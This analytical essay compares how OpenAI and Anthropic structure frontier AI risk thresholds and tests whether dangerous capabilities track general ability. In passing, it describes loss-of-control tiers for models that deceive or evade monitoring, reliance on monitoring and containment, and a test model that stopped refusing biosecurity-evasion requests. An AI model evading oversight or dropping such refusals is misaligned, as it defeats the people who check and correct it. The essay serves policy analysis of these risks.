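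Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI still planned to restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and to monitor how people used its models after release.

OpenAI didn't specify which of its five criteria persuasion failed. Besides severity, the most likely is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, since a campaign to change people's minds usually takes time and others can respond. Google makes similar points about slow harm and social defences, but it uses them to argue against very costly security and still has a threshold for manipulation. Slow harm can therefore justify a lighter response without removing the domain from the policy.

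In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's argument unconvincing. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but didn't think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the original Critical threshold, which described content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act. He also asked OpenAI's model o3, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. A model's opinion of its developer's policy is weak evidence, but the suggestion is reasonable.

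The objection is strongest for that extreme ability, because labels on AI-generated content would offer little protection against a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, including the staff responsible for containing it. It is weaker for ordinary political messaging, where it would be hard to trace thousands of deaths to one model. OpenAI didn't put persuasion in the research categories it created in the same revision, though they would have been a natural place for a danger that might become severe but isn't yet well understood.

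### A second list for regulators

OpenAI has since addressed manipulation again in another document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements for its most advanced models. The document is both OpenAI's public summary under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is connected to the EU's AI Act, and its published framework under a California law on frontier AI. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework as well.

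The regulatory document covers four "systemic" risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI sets out three tiers for each risk except manipulation, which has no defined threshold for now. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and it prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Manipulation is probably on the list because of legal requirements, since OpenAI's view of how to deal with it has barely changed.

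For cyberattack and weapons, the document's three tiers mostly divide models in the same places as the Preparedness Framework, even though they look more fine-grained. Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the wording of the framework's High and Critical levels. Tier 1 covers help that is close to what people can already find, or that falls well short of Tier 2.

The size of the harm has changed much more than the abilities. The risks in OpenAI's regulatory document include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If developers derived thresholds mechanically from harms, such a large change should have moved the upper tiers. The same abilities may lead to both sizes of disaster, but the repeated wording suggests that OpenAI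 fitted existing thresholds to a new legal definition rather than deriving them again.

Loss of control gets new wording, and parts of it resemble an AGI scale:

| Tier | General ability | Ability to escape oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks with several steps, but falls short of expert humans | Basic awareness of its situation, and deception in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
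| 2 | Broadly equivalent to an expert human on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades detection across a variety of tests |
| 3 | Better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, and works alone for long periods | Stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. The general wording makes some sense, because a model could escape control through programming, planning, persuasion or some mixture of these, and it is hard to name the smallest set of abilities it would need. But the tiers have the same problem as AGI scales. A model might match human experts at long projects and still be bad at hiding what it does, and the tier descriptions don't specify which tier it would belong in.

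Google and Anthropic define similar dangers more narrowly, or by different means. Google's tracked level focuses on whether a model can learn about its surroundings and get around basic oversight. Anthropic's threshold also depends on whether people rely heavily on the system and give it access to sensitive assets. A model with the same rating on an ability scale could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold inside an AI laboratory but stay below it in a job with few permissions.

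### A general measure for a shared safeguard

OpenAI has moved further towards a general scale. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggested setting shared benchmarks using perplexity, which it described as its closest approximation of "model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

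Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probability *p*ᵢ to each of the *N* pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2, and perfect prediction would give 1.

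The measure has serious weaknesses as a common standard. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' values are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

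A general threshold makes more sense when the safeguard is monitoring. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. If monitoring fails, a developer could miss a cyberattack, sabotage or an attempt to escape, so it can improve monitoring without knowing which danger will come first.

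OpenAI already has some checks that aren't specific to one domain. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from isolated research to internal use, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet be confident of the model's alignment. These checks could apply to every frontier model. But deciding whether a particular model should answer a novice's questions about growing a pathogen would still require a biological threat model and a biological test.

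## Why did Anthropic move away from a single series of safety levels?

OpenAI's recent proposals would add a general measure to a policy organized by danger. Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, by contrast, put every severe danger on one series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic began separating the dangers in October 2024 and stopped defining future levels in February 2026. Its reasons changed over that time. The 2026 rewrite also weakened Anthropic's promise to pause development, which drew far more attention than the change to the levels.

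### The laboratory model

Anthropic loosely based its levels on biosafety levels, the American government's system for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A level 1 laboratory handles microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and ordinary hygiene is enough. Level 2 is for moderate hazards such as salmonella. Level 3 is for organisms that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, so the laboratory also needs controlled airflow. Researchers who work with Ebola need a level 4 laboratory, where they use sealed cabinets or wear suits with their own air supply.

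In Anthropic's version, ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but weren't yet much more useful to an attacker than a search engine. Anthropic put its own 2023 models at this level. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or had a limited ability to act autonomously. Anthropic described the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It later explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the rewrite, that safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify.

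Basing its system on biosafety levels let Anthropic write rules for dangers that didn't exist yet. It would introduce each level's safeguards when a model reached that level, and it could define the higher levels later. The system also provided a reason to stop. Just as a laboratory without level 4 facilities doesn't work with Ebola, a developer without ASL-3 safeguards shouldn't build an ASL-3 model. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind.

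The analogy with biosafety levels was flawed because Anthropic's first policy used one number for both the model and its safeguards. Biologists sort organisms into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels, and the two don't always match. American guidelines put HIV in risk group 3, but a hospital can test patients' blood for it in a level 2 laboratory. Growing the virus in large amounts requires level 3.

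Dangerous organisms also have more in common than dangerous AI abilities do. Most threaten people outside the laboratory by escaping, so the same doors, cabinets and air filters help against nearly all of them. But blocking questions about pathogens does nothing to stop a model from sabotaging its developer's research. Either misuse or autonomy could put a model at ASL-3, so a model's level was in effect the highest it reached in any domain, and two models at the same level could need quite different safeguards.

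### Separating the dangers

Version 2.0, in October 2024, dealt with the first problem. "ASL" now referred only to sets of safeguards, and new capability thresholds determined when Anthropic needed them. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this let Anthropic match safeguards to "specific capabilities, rather than broad model categories". Anthropic also had separate ASL-3 standards for deployment, which covered misuse of a released model, and for security, which covered theft of its weights. A threshold could require one standard without the other. These changes brought the policy closer to real biosafety practice, which lists hazards and precautions separately.

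In March 2025, Anthropic went further in version 2.1 by splitting its threshold for AI research in two. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

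In the same update, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so the commitment would add needless complexity. To keep the commitment, Anthropic would have had to match abilities in AI research with abilities in biology, level by level. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

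The first upgrade came two months later, in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold in one domain, chemical and biological weapons. The main new protections against misuse were classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for weapons-related content. Someone who heard only that Claude was "at ASL-3" might have assumed that it had become more dangerous in general, or that Anthropic had strengthened its protections against every kind of misuse.

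That month Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In the changelog, Anthropic justifies this separately for each danger. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting round a model's restrictions) than through theft. For AI research, it was worried about a model sabotaging work inside the company. Neither danger depended much on an employee stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also had an obvious interest in making it, because it was about to have to meet the standard.

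### The end of future levels

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that it was becoming harder to rule out that it had, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to produce an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how Anthropic had mitigated them.

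Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later. Anthropic replaced the future levels with a table of four thresholds, its own plans for each, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations describe what a developer should be able to argue. For known types of weapon, for example, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic lists measures that will probably be necessary, but a developer can use others if the argument holds.

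Anthropic has removed thresholds as well as added them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that Anthropic merged the two thresholds for AI research back into one, about as high as the old AI R&D-5. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, as well as cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. It added sabotage by a model with access to sensitive assets.

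| | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | September 2023 to October 2024 | October 2024 to February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
| What a safety level names | A class of models and its safeguards | A set of safeguards | Safeguards already in use |
| What calls for stronger safeguards | Reaching the next level | Crossing a threshold in one domain | Crossing a threshold in one domain |
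| What happens if safeguards aren't ready | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, with a broader exception if competitors don't match the safeguards | Delay promised only in certain competitive situations |

Three of the four later versions each changed only one threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated research was about the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. In May it redefined the threshold for novel weapons. That threshold had referred to significant help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and now depends on whether a model can replace scarce specialists. In July Anthropic revised the research threshold again. With one general level, the company would have had to consider whether each change also affected the threshold for other dangers.

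### Which explanation fits best

Anthropic's own statements support three explanations, and each fits a different part of the story.

The first explanation is that AI models don't develop every dangerous capability at the same time. This explains the changes of 2024 and 2025 very well. Anthropic gave this reason at the time, and the activation of ASL-3 for weapons alone soon supported it. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic stopped defining future safeguards in 2026. By then Anthropic had already separated the thresholds, so it could have kept a numbered set of safeguards for each domain.

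The policy's rigidity better explains that step. Anthropic had complained about this rigidity since the policy's first year, when it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The extra days had allowed better testing. Anthropic had also promised to test with a safety margin, so that a model would need six times more effective computing power to become dangerous. In one domain its tests weren't designed to establish that margin, and it admitted that its methods couldn't predict this confidently. In version 3.4, Anthropic makes the same complaint about safeguards, calling a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

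An argument is more flexible than a list, but harder to check. Anyone with the right access can find out whether a company has installed a particular control, but experts may disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 of the policy that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to judge the arguments.

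A third explanation is that Anthropic wanted looser commitments while it was competing with other developers. Critics have made this accusation, and Anthropic's own statements support it. Its new policy says that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

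Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended the rewrite on similar grounds. Williams and Freund report that he emphasised how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and argued that even higher security standards weren't currently possible. They also say the old policy gave the company a perverse incentive to decide that its model hadn't crossed a threshold, since crossing one could bring enormous burdens or even a pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that Karnofsky, who wasn't at Anthropic when it made its earlier specific commitments, considers that strategy a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

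Competition explains why Anthropic moved its most demanding safeguards into a column of recommendations, but not why it dropped the numbered levels. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4, recommended it to the industry, and said openly that it wouldn't promise to reach it alone.

Anthropic also says that preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Separate thresholds don't solve these problems, since the biology threshold was already separate.

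### The promise to pause

A developer can set thresholds by domain and still promise to stop development. Anthropic separated its thresholds by domain 16 months before it dropped its general promise to pause. In between, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 policy also combined separate domains with a requirement to halt development in some cases.

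Both changes affected ASL-4. Anthropic had promised to have safeguards ready for this level but had barely defined it. If it defined the safeguards as strictly as it thought necessary, it might not be able to implement them alone. It could have written easier requirements, but it said that this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. It avoided both problems by removing the undefined levels and the general promise together.

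The promise had never been absolute. Williams and Freund note that a footnote in the first policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and that the second version also allowed this if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It drops that commitment if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

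Critics think the change did damage anyway. thezvi gives Anthropic credit for admitting that it wasn't going to keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them and that breaking them makes future coordination harder. In a second post on the rewrite, thezvi describes the new version as a plan of action that rests on trust, because Anthropic judges the arguments and can change the contents at any time. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, still included the loss of unilateral commitments in a list of complaints about the company that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

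Williams and Freund also disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because of the change to the pause commitment. They came to see it more positively, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and because the new policy requires regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment the company won't keep, though they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

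The criticism about trust is convincing, but it applies more to the safeguards and the promise than to treating each danger separately. If Anthropic had kept a single series of levels but replaced its duties with aspirations, the critics would have made the same complaint.

Anthropic can still slow down without a rule that requires it. In late November 2026 it delayed training its next model by six weeks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The delay was a management decision and didn't depend on a safety level. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to slow down enough to proceed safely.

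### A threshold without a level

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had said it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling in the pace of progress as well as an observed one.

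The threshold may have been met earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the figures in Anthropic's private report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it in July. Dropping the levels hasn't made it easier to recognise when a model crosses a threshold.

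The change may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit that a threshold has been met. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers have security roughly at RAND's fourth level, which it used to call the ASL-4 security standard, but it doesn't commit to doing this if other developers don't. Its own plans include ambitious security research and logging all critical AI development. Since declaring the threshold met no longer triggers the strictest safeguards, Anthropic has less reason to avoid declaring it, which fits the argument about perverse incentives. This is only one case, though, and companies also have legal reasons to disclose risks when they sell shares.

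UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic is considering updating the policy again to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for its current safeguards, and it promises to maintain protections at least that strong at both of its weapons thresholds. The name helped outsiders see that Anthropic had moved up from ASL-2 and ask what ASL-4 would require, although often nobody had decided. The November announcement had no such name, so anyone explaining it had to describe a doubling in the pace of AI progress, partly caused by automated research, that Anthropic expected but hadn't yet observed in a released model.

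## Do dangerous capabilities rise together with general ability?

Separate thresholds are more informative than a single scale only if models can cross them in different orders. If one underlying ability determined how well a model did at everything, every model would cross the thresholds in the same order, and you could tell from one number which ones it had crossed. Anthropic's main reason for splitting up its levels in 2024 and 2025 would then have been wrong.

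On ordinary tests, one common factor explains between about half and four-fifths of the differences between models. That is a large share, but a model could still be more dangerous in some area than its general ability suggests, and those are the cases a safety policy most needs to catch.

### When one number is enough

In the 1940s the social scientist Louis Guttman described the pattern that makes one number enough. Researchers now call it a Guttman scale. Here is an example with three simplified thresholds and four imaginary models.

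| Model | Helps a novice make a known biological weapon | Breaks into well-defended systems alone | Automates AI research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | 0 |
| B | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

Any model that has crossed a harder threshold has also crossed the easier ones, so you can reconstruct the whole row from the total. Of the 2³ = 8 possible rows for three yes-or-no thresholds, a Guttman scale allows only these four. A single ability would produce this pattern. If a model has general ability *g* and threshold *j* has height *t*ⱼ, the model crosses the threshold when *g* ≥ *t*ⱼ, so a model that crosses the highest threshold must also cross the lower ones.

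A fifth model, E, might be able to break into well-defended systems but unable to automate research or help a novice make a weapon. Its total would be 1, the same as model B's, so someone who knew only the total couldn't tell which of the two dangers to guard against. The scale would still fit well by Guttman's own measure. Changing one of the 15 answers would restore the pattern, so the scale reproduces 14 of them, or 93%, and researchers usually accept 90%. One odd answer is tolerable in a survey, but in a safety policy it might come from the dangerous model.

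Models can cross danger thresholds at different times even if all the dangerous capabilities depend on a single general ability. If the biological threshold requires less of that ability, models will cross it first, perhaps years before the others. But a single ability can't explain two models crossing the same thresholds in opposite orders.

Comparing one developer's successive models is a poor way to test whether dangerous capabilities rise together with general ability. If each new model is at least as good as the last in every domain, it crosses every threshold the last one crossed, and perhaps more. The results then form a Guttman scale no matter how many separate abilities are involved. A better test compares models with different strengths, preferably from the same period.

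### One factor explains most test results

Researchers look for a common ability by making a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. With twelve unrelated tests, the best sum would capture little more than a twelfth of that variation.

In practice, a single component explains most of the variation in language models' test scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. In later studies with other models and tests, the first component explained a similar share.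 *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, although up to three components in its data were larger than chance would produce.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has turned this common factor into a published score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places models and tests on the same numerical scale. Each model has a capability *C*, and each test has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score on the test follows an S-shaped curve:

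expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer chooses the capability and difficulty values that best match models' actual scores, so it can compare models that never took the same tests.

The index in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* combines 39 tests and predicts most individual scores well. But the first principal component of the same data explained only about half of the variation, probably partly because the tests are more varied and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores. A second, much smaller component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at multi-step computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics than their general level would suggest. The five highest were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness" in the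 title.

Epoch AI also calculates how similarly pairs of tests rank the models that took both. The median rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It is 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for tests in different categories. (Epoch swaps the last two figures at one point in its explanation.)

### Biology and cyber tests

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on dangerous abilities. It gave each of several dozen models a general score based on twelve ordinary tests. Among the chat models, that score captured about 71% of the variation in their test results. The paper then compared the score with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge.

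More capable models tended to know more about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The rank correlations between capability and safety score were −0.875, −0.811 and −0.860 respectively, negative only because Ren and colleagues scored models as safer when they knew less. These correlations are about as strong as the 0.815 correlation between mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams.

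This is good evidence for a common factor in hazardous knowledge, but weaker evidence about the thresholds, which concern whether someone could complete an attack or make a weapon. The chat models also ranged from the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Mixtral 8x22B, and almost any two tests of knowledge would rank models similarly across a range that wide.

### What the common factor might be

Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, which raises correlations even between unrelated skills. Similarly, height and vocabulary are closely related among children aged 4 to 16, but much less so among ten-year-olds. Safety decisions usually concern the newest models, which are more like the group of ten-year-olds.

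Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to separate general ability from the effect of release date, using 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) and twelve tests from a July 2026 leaderboard. The first factor explained 74.5% of the variation the tests had in common. After he removed the part of each score that release date could predict, that share fell to 59.6%. The drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a small rise to a fall of about 33 percentage points. Because release date also tracks real progress, the adjustment may remove some of the general ability it is meant to isolate.

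In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) instead compared models within the same period. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The share fell to 64% for models released from September 2024, when developers began training models specifically to reason at length. Krakauer treats the result as provisional because the later group has only four models, but it fits the idea that specialised training makes abilities less correlated.

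Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers improve many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a safety policy could rely on the correlation only in the deep one. In a contingent world, a developer that concentrated on hacking and neglected biology could produce model E. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world.

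The gap between dangerous capabilities and general ability is widest in specialised systems. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch's own warning that narrow models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain". A model that designs proteins but can't write an email would rank near the bottom of a general index, yet it could matter a great deal for biological risk.

### Has cyber ability left the general trend?

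Cybersecurity is the best-measured of the dangerous domains that may have advanced faster than the rest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

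A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, also found an acceleration. Using 291 tasks and tests with ten security professionals, the firm estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

But progress in one domain can speed up because general progress is speeding up. AISI compared its cyber results with METR's measurements for software tasks and found that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.2 months for software, close to the 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Cyber ability had therefore roughly kept pace with programming ability before the two new models arrived. AISI says it is unclear whether those models began a faster trend, and its tests were nearly too easy to measure them. Only six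 of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

The difference between OpenAI's recent models looks larger. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, has stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Astra's gains over Sol on more general tests were smaller and uneven. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra scored 72.6% to Sol's 65.7% on a test of computer use, and 57.9% to Sol's 37.3% on a test of command-line work.

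A jump from never succeeding to always succeeding can still come from steady improvement. AISI's older simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and can't retry, it completes all 32 in about 3% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes them in about 72%. Pass-or-fail results on long attacks matter for judging danger, but they exaggerate how much the underlying skill has improved.

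Abilities within cybersecurity also don't always rise together. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes AISI tests in which DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a simulation called The Last Ones. If Opus 4.5 beats Sonnet 4.5 on the short tasks, as seems likely, then whether DeepSeek V4-Pro ranks above Sonnet 4.5 depends on the test. AISI gives the simulation less weight because it has few scenarios. It is also unclear whether a model that fails the simulation lacks hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

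Biological ability has recently changed much less. SecureBio independently tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and found mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct step up in biological ability (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Yet OpenAI rated the same model higher than GPT-6 Astra for AI self-improvement. This is some of the best evidence that frontier models can improve in one domain without improving in another, though the biology tests may have had little room left to show improvement.

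### Which thresholds have developers declared crossed?

The table lists the main declarations by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026. In a precautionary declaration, the developer applied the stronger rules because it couldn't rule out that the model had the ability.

| Date | Developer and model | Domain | Declaration | Precautionary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI | Biology and chemistry | High | Yes |
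| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards activated | Yes |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | No |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | Automated research | Threshold met | No, but based partly on expected progress |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement | High | No |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI based its handling of Astra, which OpenAI suspected of reaching Critical in August 2026, on its cautious approach to biology in 2025. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the November ratings from OpenAI's system card. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released at High for self-improvement, but a model it used internally could have reached that level earlier.

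OpenAI's latest ratings form a Guttman scale. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Sol are both High in biology, Critical in cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same ratings in biology and cybersecurity but is High in self-improvement, so it has crossed every threshold that the other two have. This is a weak test, though, because all three models come from one developer and two are successive versions of its flagship. A model that reached High in self-improvement without reaching Critical in cybersecurity would break the pattern.

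Both companies reached a biological threshold before one for AI research, as we would expect if a single ability drove progress in both. But two domains have only two possible orders, so the companies would agree half the time by chance. Anthropic has no separate cyber threshold, so cybersecurity can't be placed in its order. Google sets critical levels for both biology and cybersecurity, so its models could be used to test OpenAI's order again.

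Differences in wording make even the dates hard to compare. The two declarations about AI research came a week apart, but OpenAI's was about how useful one model is to its researchers, while Anthropic's was about the overall pace of AI progress, which also depends on computing power and staff. The dates also depend on caution, since a developer that acts when it can't rule out an ability will record a crossing earlier than one that waits for proof. In biology, both companies first acted because they couldn't rule out the ability, so biology may have come first partly because its tests were the hardest to interpret.

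### How much a general score could predict

Zhu's study gives a rough idea of how well a general score predicts performance in a domain the score doesn't cover. He left out one test of economically useful work at a time and predicted its results from the average of the other eleven, which explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, but the gain disappeared with some prediction methods. A single score therefore works well for choosing which model is probably better at office work.

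The remaining 23% matters more near a threshold. Zhu's typical prediction error was 0.47 standard deviations. Suppose a developer's predictions of cyber ability had errors of that size that followed a bell curve. To keep the chance of missing a crossing to 5%, the developer would have to act once the predicted score came within about 0.8 standard deviations of the threshold. In Zhu's sample, that is roughly the gap between the middle model and one better than 78% of the others, so the developer would act on many harmless models. Dangerous abilities may also be harder to predict than office work, because they depend on things that ordinary tests leave out, such as laboratory skill and real defences.

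A general score can still help a developer decide which models to test first. But the developer can only use the score to judge biological weapons risk if someone has measured biological ability in models with similar scores, and those measurements have to be repeated when training methods change. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biology, Critical cybersecurity and High self-improvement. A general scale would need much the same tests to stay calibrated.

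Even if the predictions were perfect, "step 2" on such a scale would be shorthand for a list of crossed thresholds. Different dangers need different safeguards, so the developer would still have to consult the list to choose them.

The score also wouldn't show whether the safeguards worked. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to resist jailbreaks slightly less well, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's external filters switched off and found that it rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused them under the same conditions. This safeguard had weakened even though the new model was not much more capable in biology. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

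## What does a simple scale lose, and what does a detailed one cost?

A developer can look up which thresholds a model has crossed, but most other people don't. A minister or a newspaper reader hears one phrase about a new model and remembers part of it, so a separate result for each danger may leave them knowing less than a single number would.

A distinction is worth drawing for decision-makers only if some action depends on it. A designer who keeps adding distinctions for them will eventually add more than a wider audience can remember and apply consistently.

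### What a distinction is worth

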